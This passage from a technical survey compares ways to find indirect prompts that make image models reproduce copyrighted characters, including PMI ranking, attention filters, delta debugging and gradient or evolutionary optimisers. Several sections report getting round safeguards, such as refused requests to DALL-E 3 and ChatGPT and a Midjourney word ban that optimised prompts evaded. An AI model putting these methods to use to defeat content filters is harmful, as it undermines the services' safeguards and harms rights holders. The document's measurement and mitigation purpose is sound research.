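He et al. suggest that LAION probably has the advantage because its captions are closer to what an image model learns from. Developers commonly train image models on LAION and have less use for text without pictures.

The length and content of the documents probably matter too. A caption is short and belongs to one picture, so if it contains both "Mario" and "overalls", the overalls are probably in the picture. A web page may mention Mario in one paragraph and a plumber in an advertisement 2,000 words later, and the program still counts the pair. Web pages also discuss things a drawing doesn't show, such as sales figures, release dates and lawsuits. A searcher could measure how much of LAION's advantage comes from this by counting pairs in C4 only when they fall within, say, 20 words of each other. If the gap closed, the shortness of LAION's captions would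 explain it better than the fact that the model was trained on them.

Ambiguous names are a problem in all of these corpora. CopyCat's characters include Link, Woody, Goofy and Thor, but in web text "link" mostly refers to hyperlinks and "woody" often describes plants. "Mario" is also a common first name, so some captions that contain it will be about other people. The published procedure counts documents that contain both the name and the candidate word, so for Link it would rank words like "click" too highly. Counting only captions that also contain "Zelda" would remove most of the noise but leave a smaller sample. The same ambiguity affects the text encoder, since its embedding of "Link" has to represent both the hero and the hyperlink.

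### Correcting for common words

Raw counts also favour words that are common everywhere. "Red" may appear in more Mario captions than "plumber" because it appears in more captions of every kind. GPT-4's first stage reduces this problem, since it wouldn't propose "the" or "photo" as a keyword for Mario, but it could reasonably propose "red" or "hat".

The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the number of shared captions with the number that chance would produce:

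PMI(w, C) = log₂ [ N · n(w, C) / ( n(w) · n(C) ) ]

Here N is the number of captions, n(w) and n(C) are the numbers that contain the word w and the name C, and n(w, C) is the number that contain both. A PMI of 0 means the two appear together as often as unrelated words would. Each additional point doubles how often they appear together relative to that baseline, so a PMI of 3 means eight times as often.

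The counts below are invented to show the calculation. They assume two billion captions, of which 200,000 contain "Mario".

| Word | Captions with the word | Captions with the word and "Mario" | Rank by count | PMI | Rank by PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 60,000,000 | 12,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 6 |
| hat | 10,000,000 | 8,000 | 2 | 3.0 | 5 |
| videogame | 500,000 | 3,200 | 3 | 6.0 | 2 |
| overalls | 1,000,000 | 1,600 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
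| plumber | 400,000 | 1,280 | 5 | 5.0 | 3 |
| vidoegame (misspelled) | 40 | 4 | 6 | 10.0 | 1 |

One caption in 10,000 contains "Mario", so we would expect the name to appear by chance in 6,000 of the 60 million captions with "red". The invented count is 12,000, twice as many, so the PMI is 1. For "plumber", we would expect 40 captions and the table has 1,280, 32 times as many, so the PMI is 5. The top two correctly spelled words are "red" and "hat" by count, but "videogame" and "plumber" by PMI.

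For a single character, N and n(C) are the same for every word, so PMI ranks words by n(w, C)/n(w), the share of a word's captions that name Mario. Raw counts rank them by n(w, C)/n(C), the share of Mario's captions that contain the word. The first share is closer to the task, because a searcher types the word and wants the model to produce Mario.

PMI has the opposite weakness of favoring rare words. Four shared captions out of 40 are enough to put the misspelling "vidoegame" first, though a model could hardly have learned much from 40 pictures among two billion. The standard remedy is to drop words with fewer than a minimum number of shared captions, such as 100. He and colleagues ranked words by raw counts, which worked well, but they didn't test PMI, so it is unknown whether PMI would find more characters. PMI requires one extra count per word, and a searcher can settle the question for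 a particular model by trying the top five words from each ranking.

Neither score accounts for combinations of words. In the invented table, fewer than 1% of the captions containing "videogame" name Mario, and the same is true of "plumber". If 900 captions contained both words and 600 of those named him, the share for the pair would be 67%. Ranking single words can also fill the top places with near-duplicates, such as "red hat" and "red cap", that add little to each other. Fifty candidates make only 1,225 pairs, so a program can count them all in the captions as easily as it counts single words. But generating images for every pair, at 20 seeds each, would take about two and a half days on Playground.

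### Picking words by attention

An earlier method, by Zhang and colleagues, finds the important words using attention maps from the image model. The prompt is a topic, such as "the legend of zelda breath of the wild poster". As the model generates the image, each of its cross-attention layers produces an attention map for every word, a grid of numbers that records how strongly each part of the image draws on that word. The keyword extractor takes the maps from the last denoising step, averages them within each layer and passes them through two filters.

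The soft filter measures how far a map's bright spots stand out from its typical values:

I_soft(M) = 90th percentile of M − median of M

The soft filter keeps a word if, in at least one layer, its score is above the average for the words in the prompt. The hard filter standardises the values in each attention map and measures the share above 1.96, which would be 2.5% in a normal distribution. It keeps a word only if this share exceeds 2.5% in every layer. Because the soft filter keeps some irrelevant words and the hard filter drops some relevant ones, Zhang and colleagues use both, which they say strikes a balance. They don't explain how they merge the two lists.

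The effect of the filters depends on the number of attention layers, which is 16 in the older Stable Diffusion models in the study and 70 in Stable Diffusion XL. With 70 layers, a word has many more chances to pass the soft filter and to fail the hard one, so the two lists will tend to differ more on the larger model.

GPT-3.5 then builds the keywords into phrases and the phrases into sentences. Under its instructions, it must not refer to the topic and must "use words that are challenging to represent visually". The second instruction is useful because a sentence full of abstract words gives the image model little to draw except the keyword. For the video game *Halo*, one result mentions a halo on a warrior, and the rest is about resolve and gallantry.

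Finally, Zhang and colleagues discard the sentences that are least likely to work. They feed the topic and each sentence separately into the cross-attention layers, with everything else held fixed, and keep the sentences whose output is closest to the topic's. On Stable Diffusion XL, the average distance was 59.3 with this pruning and 74.4 without it. They present this as evidence that pruning is effective, but selecting for small distances is bound to lower the average. Comparing hit rates with and without pruning would be more useful.

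### Topics with no generic words in them

The extractor can only select words from the topic it receives, so it can extract only "elsa" from "elsa" and cannot get "videogame, plumber" from "mario". Zhang and colleagues call such topics Class I, meaning that every combination of extracted keywords that produces the copyrighted content includes a sensitive word, which is a highly specific word such as a character or brand name. "Bitcoin logo" is another example, because "logo" alone won't produce the Bitcoin symbol.

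The study covers 25 topics (11 from films, 10 from games and 4 logos). Its topic list marks ten as Class I, including Batman, Superman, Spider-Man, Elsa and the Starbucks logo. The text is inconsistent about two of the ten, Captain America and the *Star Wars* droid. The extractor therefore has no usable generic word for up to 40% of a fairly small set.

Zhang and colleagues get around this by writing a substitute phrase, which they call a synonym. Sometimes the phrase names a broader category that the target dominates, such as "cryptocurrency" for Bitcoin or "a superhero" for Superman. Other times it uses a second meaning of the word that would reveal the target, as in "marvel at the hero" for Marvel's superheroes. The team also wrote substitute phrases for six topics outside Class I because this made the prompts work more consistently, so only nine of the 25 topics had none.

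Many of the resulting prompts would not count as indirect anchors under He and colleagues' definition. The phrase for *Assassin's Creed* is "an assassin's creed", and one prompt for *The Last of Us* starts with "The very last of us". These phrases read innocently in English, but they give the image model nearly the same tokens as the title would. Other phrases leave out the name but describe the target so closely that any reader would recognize it, such as "a superhero dressed as a bat". Zhang and colleagues claim that the prompts are unrelated to the topics, citing BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, which stayed below 0.6. This is weak support, because a long sentence may score low against a two-word title even when it contains the title.

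The same caution applies to the main result. About 70% of the images from five Stable Diffusion models, and more than half of those from Stable Diffusion XL, contained at least one region that closely matched a region in the reference pictures. The sample was respectable, with ten prompts per topic and ten images per prompt. But Zhang and colleagues looked for topics that have an ambiguous title or dominate their category, and they describe the final 25 as having already shown a tendency to produce such images. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a character chosen at random.

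GPT-4's list solves the Class I problem because it supplies words that aren't in the name. Attention maps can then show which of those words the image model is using in a prompt that works, something neither captions nor embeddings can do.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much of the image model a searcher has to be able to see.

| Method | What it needs | For an outsider testing a closed service |
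|---|---|---|
| Language model's own order | A language model that knows the target | Works unchanged |
| Co-occurrence | A searchable set of captions | Works with public captions in place of the real ones |
| EmbeddingSim | The image model's text encoder | Needs another model's encoder as a substitute |
| Attention maps | The whole image model, running locally | Works only on an open model, whose results may not carry over |

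The most effective ranking depends on data that has become harder to get. To search the corpora, He and colleagues used the method of *What's In My Big Data?*, a 2023 project for indexing large training sets, but they don't say whether others can still query the LAION index. LAION took the original collection offline in December 2023, after researchers found links to child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Anyone planning to use an index should first confirm that they can access it. Without an index, a searcher can download a set of captions and count the words directly. This is simple but slow for two billion captions, though a random sample would be enough for a famous character.

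For closed models such as DALL-E 3, an outsider has neither the encoder nor the training captions, and public captions may be a poor substitute. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on captions written by another model, which describe pictures differently from the text people put on web pages. The remaining option is to rank the words with public data or a language model, test them on an open model, and then retest the ones that worked on the closed model.

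There is some evidence that words carry over in this way. DALL-E 3 refused requests that named a character, but He and colleagues still obtained recognisable characters from some of their 60-word descriptions. Zhang and colleagues report that ChatGPT refused a direct request for copyrighted material, then drew the Superman logo when given one of their generic prompts. Both are selected examples without a rate, so they establish that transfer happens but not how often. A closed service may also reword a prompt before it reaches the image model, so a failure doesn't show that the word has no effect on the model, and a success may be partly due to words the service added.

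These limits apply only to people outside the company that runs a closed model. The company has the model's text encoder, attention maps and training captions, so it can run all of these rankings and count co-occurrence in the actual training data instead of a public substitute.

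## Cutting a working prompt down to the fewest words

Ranking helps a searcher choose which words to try, but it doesn't show which ones a working prompt needs. If a prompt of 20 keywords produces Mario, two of those words may be enough on their own, and a company worried about users generating him by accident needs to find those two.

"Fewest words" can mean two different things. Let h(S) be the hit rate of a prompt made from the words S, and let θ be the hit rate the searcher requires. S is a minimal prompt if

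h(S) ≥ θ, and h(S without w) < θ for every word w in S

so dropping any one word ruins it. S is a shortest prompt if h(S) ≥ θ and no prompt with fewer words reaches θ.

Checking that a prompt is minimal takes one test per word. For 20 words at 20 seeds each, that is 400 images, or 34 minutes at the 5.1 seconds per image that He and colleagues report for Playground. Finding a shortest prompt is also feasible if it has only one or two words, since 20 words give 210 single words and pairs, which take six hours to test. But showing that a ten-word prompt is the shortest possible from those 20 words would mean testing all 431,909 smaller combinations, which would take about 17 months. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* draws the same distinction for inputs that crash a program and calls the smallest one "almost impossible to compute". Even then, the search would cover only the words on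 the list, and a shorter prompt might use a word that nobody thought of, such as "screencap" for film frames.

A minimal prompt can contain a smaller trigger prompt. Suppose "videogame, plumber, black, white" produces Mario in greyscale, but with only one of the colours the model draws some other plumber in black or white overalls. The prompt is minimal because removing either colour alone makes it fail, but "videogame, plumber" would still produce Mario.

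This can't happen if adding words never spoils a trigger prompt, a property that Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, call monotony. There is some evidence of monotony in image models. He et al. added irrelevant words such as "dancing" or "swimming" to characters' names, and this generally didn't change how many characters appeared. But a name is a much stronger cue than a generic keyword, and adding "photograph" to "videogame, plumber" could well produce a real plumber instead of Mario.

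The same experiments by He and colleagues show that a search should cut whole words without changing the spelling of the rest. One wrong letter in each name reduced the count from about 30 characters to 8, far more than an irrelevant word did. They tested misspellings only in names, so a searcher who finds "videogame, plumber" should still test "video game plumber" and "plumbers" separately.

### Dropping one word at a time

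The simplest procedure is to remove a word, test what is left, and put the word back if the prompt stops working. In the invented example below, the searcher wants a prompt that works more than half the time and accepts a cut only if at least 15 of 20 images are hits.

| Prompt tested | Hits in 20 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| red, moustache, videogame, plumber, jumping | 17 | Starting prompt |
| moustache, videogame, plumber, jumping | 17 | Drop "red" |
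| videogame, plumber, jumping | 16 | Drop "moustache" |
| plumber, jumping | 0 | Keep "videogame" |
| videogame, jumping | 1 | Keep "plumber" |
| videogame, plumber | 16 | Drop "jumping" |

Five cuts at 20 seeds each take 100 images, or eight and a half minutes.

Scoring the words one at a time would have missed this pair, because each word is too general on its own and only the combination points to Mario. Suppose that "moustache" alone gives 3 hits in 20, "red" gives 2, "videogame" gives 1, and "plumber" and "jumping" give none. A searcher who kept the best two would test "moustache, red" and throw out "plumber", one of the two words in the pair.

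Scoring each phrase by the effect of removing it from the full prompt can mislead when the prompt contains near-duplicates. If it has both "red hat" and "red cap" and needs only one of them, removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Removing phrases one at a time, without putting them back, avoids this mistake, because once "red hat" is gone, "red cap" becomes necessary.

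The order of the cuts decides which words survive. It makes sense to try dropping the most revealing words first, so that the final prompt is as generic as possible. If adding words to a working prompt can stop it from working, a word that was necessary early on may become removable after other cuts, so the searcher has to repeat the pass until it removes nothing.

Each decision also depends on luck. If the searcher accepted a cut whenever at least 10 of 20 images were hits, a cut that lowered the true hit rate to 40% would still pass about 24% of the time, and several such mistakes could add up. Requiring at least 15 hits makes these mistakes rare but rejects many good cuts. A better rule is to accept a cut at 15 or more hits, reject it at 5 or fewer, and generate more images for anything in between.

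Using the same seeds before and after a cut should also help, because some of the random variation then affects both sets of images equally. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that different prompts often give images with similar layouts and colours if they start from the same noise.

### Delta debugging

Software engineers had the same problem with bug reports. In July 1999, the Mozilla browser project had more than 370 open reports waiting for someone to strip out the irrelevant detail, and it offered volunteers a T-shirt for simplifying 20 of them. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, automated the job with an algorithm called ddmin, the minimising form of delta debugging. Applied to a prompt, it works as follows:

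1. Split the prompt into two halves and test each one. If a half still works, keep it and start again from there.
2. If neither half works, split the prompt into twice as many parts. Test each part alone, and then test the whole prompt with each part removed.
3. If a part works alone, keep only that part and return to halves. If the prompt works without some part, remove that part and continue with the others.
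4. If nothing works, split again. Stop when every part is a single word and no word can go.

Hildebrandt and Zeller prove that no single word can be removed from ddmin's result without the prompt ceasing to work. For a prompt of n words, ddmin takes at most n² + 3n tests. If a single word is responsible and every prompt containing it works, ddmin takes at most about 2 log₂ n tests.

For a 60-word description, those limits are 3,780 tests and 12 tests. At 20 seeds per test, the first would take four and a half days and the second 20 minutes. Dropping the words one at a time would take 60 tests, or 1.7 hours, if one pass is enough. Delta debugging therefore saves time when only a few words matter, and it saves the most on long inputs. It reduced a web page that crashed Mozilla from 896 lines to one in 57 tests.

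On short inputs, ddmin can be slower than the simple method of dropping one part at a time. In Hildebrandt and Zeller's example with eight parts, three of them necessary, ddmin needs 19 tests and the simple method would need eight. On the five-word Mario prompt, ddmin would take eight tests instead of five.

Grouping the items to be cut can save more tests than changing the algorithm. Cleve and Zeller describe a search through 8,721 changes to a debugging program's source code for the one that had broken it. Delta debugging found that change in 470 tests when it treated the changes as an unstructured list, in 289 when they were grouped by file and directory, and in 97 when they were grouped by function. A prompt can similarly be shortened by cutting whole phrases, such as "bushy moustache", before single words. *SkillReducer* (2026), which shortens the descriptions used to route requests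 to an AI agent's skills, also cuts clause by clause, because these descriptions divide naturally into independent units of meaning.

*Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) had already used the algorithm on inputs to trained models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applied it to prompts, minimising a worked example that shows a language model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Across six models and two temperature settings (which control how random the output is), ddmin removed an average of 65.3% of the example's characters without changing the formulas. The necessary parts were mainly the labels and logical expressions, and much of the ordinary English could be removed.

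Individual results ranged from 38.4% to 87.3% around that average, so the redundant share of a prompt depends heavily on the model. The test was also narrow, since the shortened example only had to preserve the answers to two sets of requests. Some shortened examples also worked on other models, which is encouraging for anyone who must search on an open image model and then test a closed one.

Alfageeh and colleagues accepted a cut only if a second run gave the same successful result, and treated the test as unresolved if the runs disagreed. Two runs are too few for image prompts, because a prompt that produces Mario half the time would pass two single-image tests in a quarter of attempts. A searcher needs to measure the hit rate over many seeds.

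### Testing every pair

Deleting words requires a prompt that already works. If no longer prompt works, or if the searcher wants every short prompt instead of just one, they can start with pairs of words and add more.

Testing all 1,225 pairs of 50 candidates at 20 seeds each takes two and a half days, with about 35 hours spent generating the images and the rest running the detector. Generating the images for all 19,600 possible triples would take 23 days.

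Screening the pairs first saves considerable time. The searcher could test every pair on five seeds, which takes under nine hours, and continue only with pairs that give at least two hits. A pair with a true hit rate of 60% has a 91% chance of passing, and weaker pairs have a lower chance. If all the other pairs hit 10% of the time, about 100 of them will also pass, and testing those on 20 new seeds each takes another three hours.

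If a 20-word prompt already produces the character, cutting it down is much faster, at 34 minutes for one pass. But each order of cuts gives only one minimal prompt, which isn't enough for a company that wants to know every pair of words that might produce the character for its customers by accident.

### Winners that were only lucky

With so many pairs, some will do well by chance. Suppose that every pair has a true hit rate of exactly 10%, so none is better than any other. The chance that a particular pair gives 7 or more hits in 20 is

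P(X ≥ 7) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 7 to 20, ≈ 0.0024

This is very unlikely for any one pair, but across 1,225 pairs we should expect 2.9 to reach a measured rate of at least 35% by chance and look like triggers.

A confidence interval doesn't protect against this. The interval for 7 hits in 20 is 18% to 57%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. The formula is valid only if the searcher chose the prompt before seeing its results, but here the searcher chose it because of them.

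Detector errors can make the problem much worse. If the detector wrongly flags 15% of images, about 27 pairs will have 7 or more hits even when the model never draws the character.

The remedy is again to retest the winners on fresh seeds, because the old seeds would normally reproduce the same images, including any lucky hits. On 200 fresh seeds, a pair with a true rate of 10% will give about 20 hits, with a confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%. Retesting three pairs this way takes under an hour. Retesting won't remove false alarms, so a person still has to check some of the images.

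Strong triggers are much less likely to be flukes. If every pair really hits 10% of the time, the chance that any of the 1,225 hits 10 or more times in 20 tries is below 1%. Pairs that score well by luck are mostly mistaken for weak triggers, which still matter to a company with millions of users.

Cutting a prompt also selects for lucky results, because the searcher keeps each cut that happened to test well. The final prompt therefore needs to be tested on seeds that weren't used in the search, and so does each version of it with one word removed. Otherwise, a word may seem necessary only because the prompt happened to fail without it on the seeds used in the search.

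### Which words carry a memorised picture

For memorised pictures, Wen and colleagues found a way to estimate each word's importance without testing combinations, which they consider inefficient for long prompts. It uses the difference that classifier-free guidance exaggerates, between the noise the network predicts with the prompt and without it:

L(xₜ, e) = ‖ε(xₜ, e) − ε(xₜ, ∅)‖

Here xₜ is the noisy image at step t and e is the embedding of the prompt. For most prompts, the final image depends a lot on the starting noise, but a memorised prompt steers generation towards the same image whatever the starting noise, so L is unusually large.

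Wen and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts known to reproduce training images in Stable Diffusion v1 and 2,000 they assumed were not memorised. The method detected 76% of the memorised prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others using only the first denoising step of one image, which took 0.2 seconds. It detected 98% with four images and ten steps.

To find the tokens responsible, they calculate how strongly L reacts to a small change in each token's embedding eᵢ, averaged over the T denoising steps:

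score(i) = (1/T) · Σ ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

A high score means that a small change to that token would noticeably change how strongly the text affects the image. In the paper's examples, which include Hokusai's *Great Wave*, changing the two highest-scoring tokens stopped the model from reproducing the memorised image, while extensive changes to the other tokens did not. Some of the important tokens were symbols or trivial-looking words that a person would be unlikely to pick out. The evidence for these scores is a handful of illustrated examples without a success rate, so it is much weaker than the evidence for the detection method.

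Later work supports the idea that a few tokens are mostly responsible for a memorised image. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) blocked the tokens of each prompt one at a time, starting with those that received the least attention. Memorised images barely changed even with 60% of the tokens blocked, then changed rapidly after 90%. Ordinary images started changing much earlier.

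But attention doesn't always lead back to a word. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) describes a finding by Chen and colleagues that, in the last denoising steps of memorised images, attention concentrates on the marker that ends the prompt. A searcher can't test that marker by removing it, and it doesn't reveal which of the typed words mattered.

It is also uncertain how well Wen and colleagues' scores would work for characters. Mario can appear in any pose, so the text doesn't have to override the starting noise as completely as it does for one fixed picture. A sensible use of the scores is to cut the lowest-scoring words first, checking each cut by generating images. Computing the scores requires an open model, since the gradient has to pass through the whole network.

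### The shortest prompt for a passage of text

For language models, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned the length of the shortest prompt into a measure of memorisation. For a model M and a passage y, the adversarial compression ratio is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where x* is the shortest prompt that makes M produce y exactly, and the bars count tokens. If six tokens are enough to produce a 30-token passage, the ratio is 5. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a passage from the training data as memorised if the ratio is above 1. The reasoning is that a very short prompt can't contain the passage, so the rest must be stored in the model.

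A high ratio can occur without memorisation. For example, a request to count from 1 to 1,000 is far shorter than its answer, but the model can work the answer out. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave such cases aside because they are mainly interested in creative works.

MiniPrompt looks for x*, the shortest prompt that produces the passage, among all possible token sequences. It starts with five random tokens and runs up to 200 steps of GCG, which uses gradients to choose token replacements. If the resulting prompt produces the passage, MiniPrompt starts again with one token fewer. If not, it adds five tokens and allows 20% more steps. Because GCG may miss a shorter prompt that works, the shortest one found gives only a lower bound on the true ratio.

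Many famous quotations had high ratios and text published after the models' training had low ones, which is broadly what such a measure should show. Fine-tuning models to forget particular content lowered the ratios only slightly, which suggests that the models still contained it.

The measure doesn't transfer directly to images. Schwarzschild and colleagues always take the model's most probable next token, so one run shows whether a prompt reproduces the passage exactly. Testing an image prompt requires many seeds and a detector to recognize the character, and a character like Mario has no obvious length in tokens.

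MiniPrompt can find shorter prompts than deletion can, because it can use any token in the vocabulary and not just the words in the original prompt. But its prompts are often strings of word fragments that no customer would type by accident, whereas deleting words from an ordinary English prompt leaves only ordinary English words.

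## Searching the vocabulary by optimisation

Ranking candidate words and cutting down a prompt both work only with words the searcher already has. If all those words fail, or the searcher wants to know what else might produce Mario, the remaining option is to search the model's whole vocabulary.

Trying everything would take far too long. CLIP, a model whose text encoder many image generators use, has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens. Generating and judging one image per token on Playground would take five days, and one image per ordered pair would take nearly 700 years. An optimiser instead starts with some sequence of tokens, changes it, and keeps the changes that raise a score. The search is then for

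c* = argmax S(c), over all sequences c of n tokens from V without B

where V is the vocabulary, B is the set of banned tokens, such as the target's name and its variants, and S is the score.

### What to score and what to ban

The obvious score is the hit rate, but measuring it requires generating images at every step, which is too slow. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a typical optimiser would need at least 512 images per step. Generating and judging them on Playground would take about 77 minutes, so the 3,000 steps allowed in the paper would take more than five months.

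Most optimisers use CLIP for the score instead. OpenAI trained it on captioned images so that its text encoder and its image encoder produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption. If I is a set of reference pictures of the target, the score is the average similarity between the candidate text and those pictures:

S(c) = (1/|I|) · Σ cos( f_text(c), f_img(i) ), summed over the pictures i in I

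This score is called alignment. For Mario, the set could be 50 pictures of him, so the search doesn't need his name. Computing alignment also takes little compute, because the picture vectors stay the same and each new candidate needs only one pass through the text encoder. But alignment measures how well a text matches some pictures, which is only a proxy for what the generator will draw from that text.

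Banning the name as a single token isn't enough, because the name may be split over several tokens and two fragments can spell it. The vocabulary also contains some titles as single tokens, written without spaces. When Williams and colleagues searched for words to match a picture of a goblin, one optimiser returned "criticalrole", after *Critical Role*, a web series based on Dungeons & Dragons. A search should therefore ban every token that contains the name, an alias or the title of the franchise, and check the joined text of each candidate for the same strings.

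A search may still find prompts that produce a target after a word is banned. Midjourney had blocked the word "Afghan" because of a copyright issue with a famous photograph of an Afghan girl. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) excluded that word from their search in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* and still found a prompt that made Midjourney reproduce the photograph. This is a single example without a success rate. The prompt also seemed to link the girl to the Taliban, which is false, so a word can help produce a target without describing it accurately.

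### Following the gradient

If the searcher can run the scoring model backwards, its gradient shows which changes to the embeddings would raise the score. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used this to find prompts for language models that fill in a blank. Their procedure is:

1. Start with placeholder tokens in every position.
2. Choose a position and compute the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding there.
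3. Use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the score, and keep the best k.
4. Run the model on each of those k tokens, keep the best one, and repeat.

The estimate in step 3 is a first-order approximation. If e_x is the embedding of the current token and e_w is that of its replacement, then

S(with w) − S(with x) ≈ (e_w − e_x) · ∇S

Since e_x is the same for every replacement, ranking the tokens only requires e_w · ∇S, and one gradient is enough to rank the whole vocabulary. The approximation is accurate for small changes, but replacing a word is usually a large change, so step 4 is needed to catch wrong estimates.

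One of the resulting prompts is "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which no person would think of writing. When Shin and colleagues put these words after film reviews, the language model RoBERTa classified the reviews as positive or negative with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for the handwritten prompt "this movie was".

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which MiniPrompt uses to find the shortest prompt for a passage, works in much the same way. It ranks possible swaps at all positions together, tests a random batch of the promising ones, and makes the best swap.

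PEZ, the method of Wen and colleagues, moves the embeddings themselves. It keeps a continuous vector for each position, and at every step it finds the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the continuous vectors:

P ← P − γ · ∇L( Proj(P) )

Here P is the list of vectors, Proj replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding, γ is the step size, and the loss L is 1 minus the alignment.

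Suppose embeddings had only one number, with "hat" at 0 and "plumber" at 1, and each step moved the vector 0.1 towards "plumber". A method that rounded to the nearest token after every step would return to "hat" each time. PEZ keeps the unrounded value, so after six steps it is at 0.6 and the nearest token becomes "plumber".

PEZ's eight-token prompts produced images with a similarity of 0.697 to the target pictures from LAION, measured by a larger CLIP model that the search hadn't used. CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes a caption and adds keywords from a bank of over 100,000 phrases, scored 0.707 with about 77 tokens but only 0.539 with eight. The PEZ prompts mixed real words with gibberish. Those for a picture of a campfire under the stars included "campfire" and "milkyway".

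Adding tokens to the prompt kept improving the score that PEZ was optimising, but the generated images matched the targets best at around 16 tokens. Beyond that, extra tokens fitted the prompt more closely to CLIP without helping the image model.

Wen and colleagues also tried allowing only tokens from CLIP Interrogator's keyword bank. Similarity rose slightly on all four of their image collections, for example from 0.697 to 0.702 on LAION and from 0.602 to 0.629 on celebrity portraits. Confining the search to ordinary words, to keep out names and fragments, therefore might not reduce similarity. However, the bank included more than 5,000 artists' names, so a list of purely generic words might do worse.

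PEZ can also work without reference pictures, by looking for tokens whose embedding is close to that of another text. Wen and colleagues used this to shorten prompts, and in their examples three or four tokens still gave images very similar in concept to the originals. A searcher could use "Mario" as the target text and exclude that word from the results. This would extend EmbeddingSim from single words to sequences, but it would have the same drawback, since the closest matches may also be the most obvious giveaways.

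### A vector without words

Textual inversion solves a related problem, but it returns a new vector instead of existing words. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, use pictures of a concept to optimise this vector, which they call a pseudo-word, in the image model's embedding space. A user can then put the pseudo-word into a sentence in place of a real word to generate the concept in a new scene.

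An optimised vector is useful for generating more pictures of a particular toy or pet, but a customer can't type a vector into a text box. Rounding the vector to the nearest tokens loses most of its effect. Optimised vectors also transfer poorly between models. When Wen and colleagues optimised eight free vectors on CLIP and gave them to Stable Diffusion, which used the same text encoder, the similarity on LAION was 0.408, compared with 0.697 for PEZ's real tokens. Producing Mario from an optimised vector therefore isn't evidence that any ordinary words would produce him.

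### Breeding candidates

Evolutionary search doesn't need gradients. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate prompts, scores them, and builds new ones from those that score well. Crossover combines two parent prompts, and mutation makes random changes to the result.

The simplest version copies some tokens from each parent and occasionally replaces one with a random token. A mutation is as likely to replace "plumber" with "Tuesday" as with "handyman", so the method has no way to favour small changes in meaning. Picking a token with a nearby number wouldn't help, because token numbers don't reflect meaning.

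Zheng and Fang (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, try to fix this by moving crossover and mutation into the embedding space. Their method, EmbGA, looks for a concept that appears in a set of images but not in the accompanying prompt. Given a prompt x and images I, it searches for the tokens c that maximise

S(c) = (1/|I|) · Σ cos( f_text(x followed by c), f_img(i) ), summed over the images i in I

For Mario, x could be a neutral phrase such as "a picture of". Each generation works as follows:

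1. **Selection.** Draw three candidates at random and make the best one a parent. Choose a different second parent in the same way.
2. **Crossover.** At each position, mix the parents' embeddings p and q to get o = r·p + (1 − r)·q, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. Do this twice to get two offspring.
3. **Mutation.** With probability m, move a position towards the embedding E(w) of a random token w, giving o′ = α·o + (1 − α)·E(w), where α is also random between 0 and 1.
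4. **Projection.** Replace each position with the nearest real token and compute the score.
5. **Replacement.** Compare each offspring with the parent it most resembles, and keep whichever scores higher. This stops one family of similar prompts from taking over the population.

Suppose each embedding had two numbers, with "videogame" at (0, 4), "overalls" at (4, 0) and "plumber" at (3, 2). If one parent has "videogame" and the other has "overalls" in the same position, and r is 0.25, crossover gives (3, 1). The nearest token is "plumber", which neither parent contained.

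This may happen less often in practice, because real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, where unrelated words tend to be about equally far apart. A point on the line between two such words is usually closer to one of them than to any third word. If that is true of CLIP's vocabulary, crossover usually picks one parent's token, and a mutation leaves the token unchanged about half the time.

Zheng and Fang found that EmbGA remained stable as they raised the mutation rate, and that the version using plain tokens did worse at every nonzero rate. They credit EmbGA's smaller changes, but EmbGA might also benefit because fewer of its mutations take effect. They don't report how often projection returned a new word. Comparing EmbGA with the plain version at half the mutation rate would help separate these explanations.

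### Letting a language model propose the wording

A language model can make small changes to a prompt's meaning without access to embeddings. EvoPrompt keeps a population of prompts and has a language model perform crossover and mutation by rewriting them in ordinary language. OPRO gives a language model the earlier candidates with their scores and asks it for better ones. He and colleagues also get their words from a language model, but they don't feed the results back to it.

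A language model's suggestions are readable and usually relevant, because it has learned associations such as the one between plumbers and overalls. But every candidate requires a call to the language model, which is much slower than running a small text encoder.

PRISM, another method of this kind, scores its prompts by generating images. A vision-language model writes a prompt from the reference pictures, a fast image model generates an image, and the vision-language model scores it and revises the prompt. Williams and colleagues ran six of these searches in parallel for five rounds each, so PRISM needed only about 30 prompts per target.

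### Seven optimisers on six concepts

Zheng and Fang compared EmbGA with AutoPrompt, GCG, PEZ, EvoPrompt, OPRO and a plain genetic algorithm they call DiscreteGA. They tested six concepts, including a bald president in a red tie, a female professor, and Einstein in a top hat. They gave each optimiser 500 images showing the concept and a prompt that left it out, such as "President is writing a speech for the nation". The optimiser had to add about ten tokens to the prompt.

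To measure grounding, a separate language model labelled every token in the result. A token scored 1 if it described the concept explicitly, 0.5 if implicitly, and 0 if it was unrelated. The grounding score is the average of these scores.

The researchers ran the test with two budgets. With the large budget, the two genetic algorithms had populations of 4,000, AutoPrompt and GCG considered the top 512 swaps, and PEZ had 1,000 starting points. EvoPrompt and OPRO were limited to 100 candidates because of their cost. With the small budget, the limit was 100 for every method.

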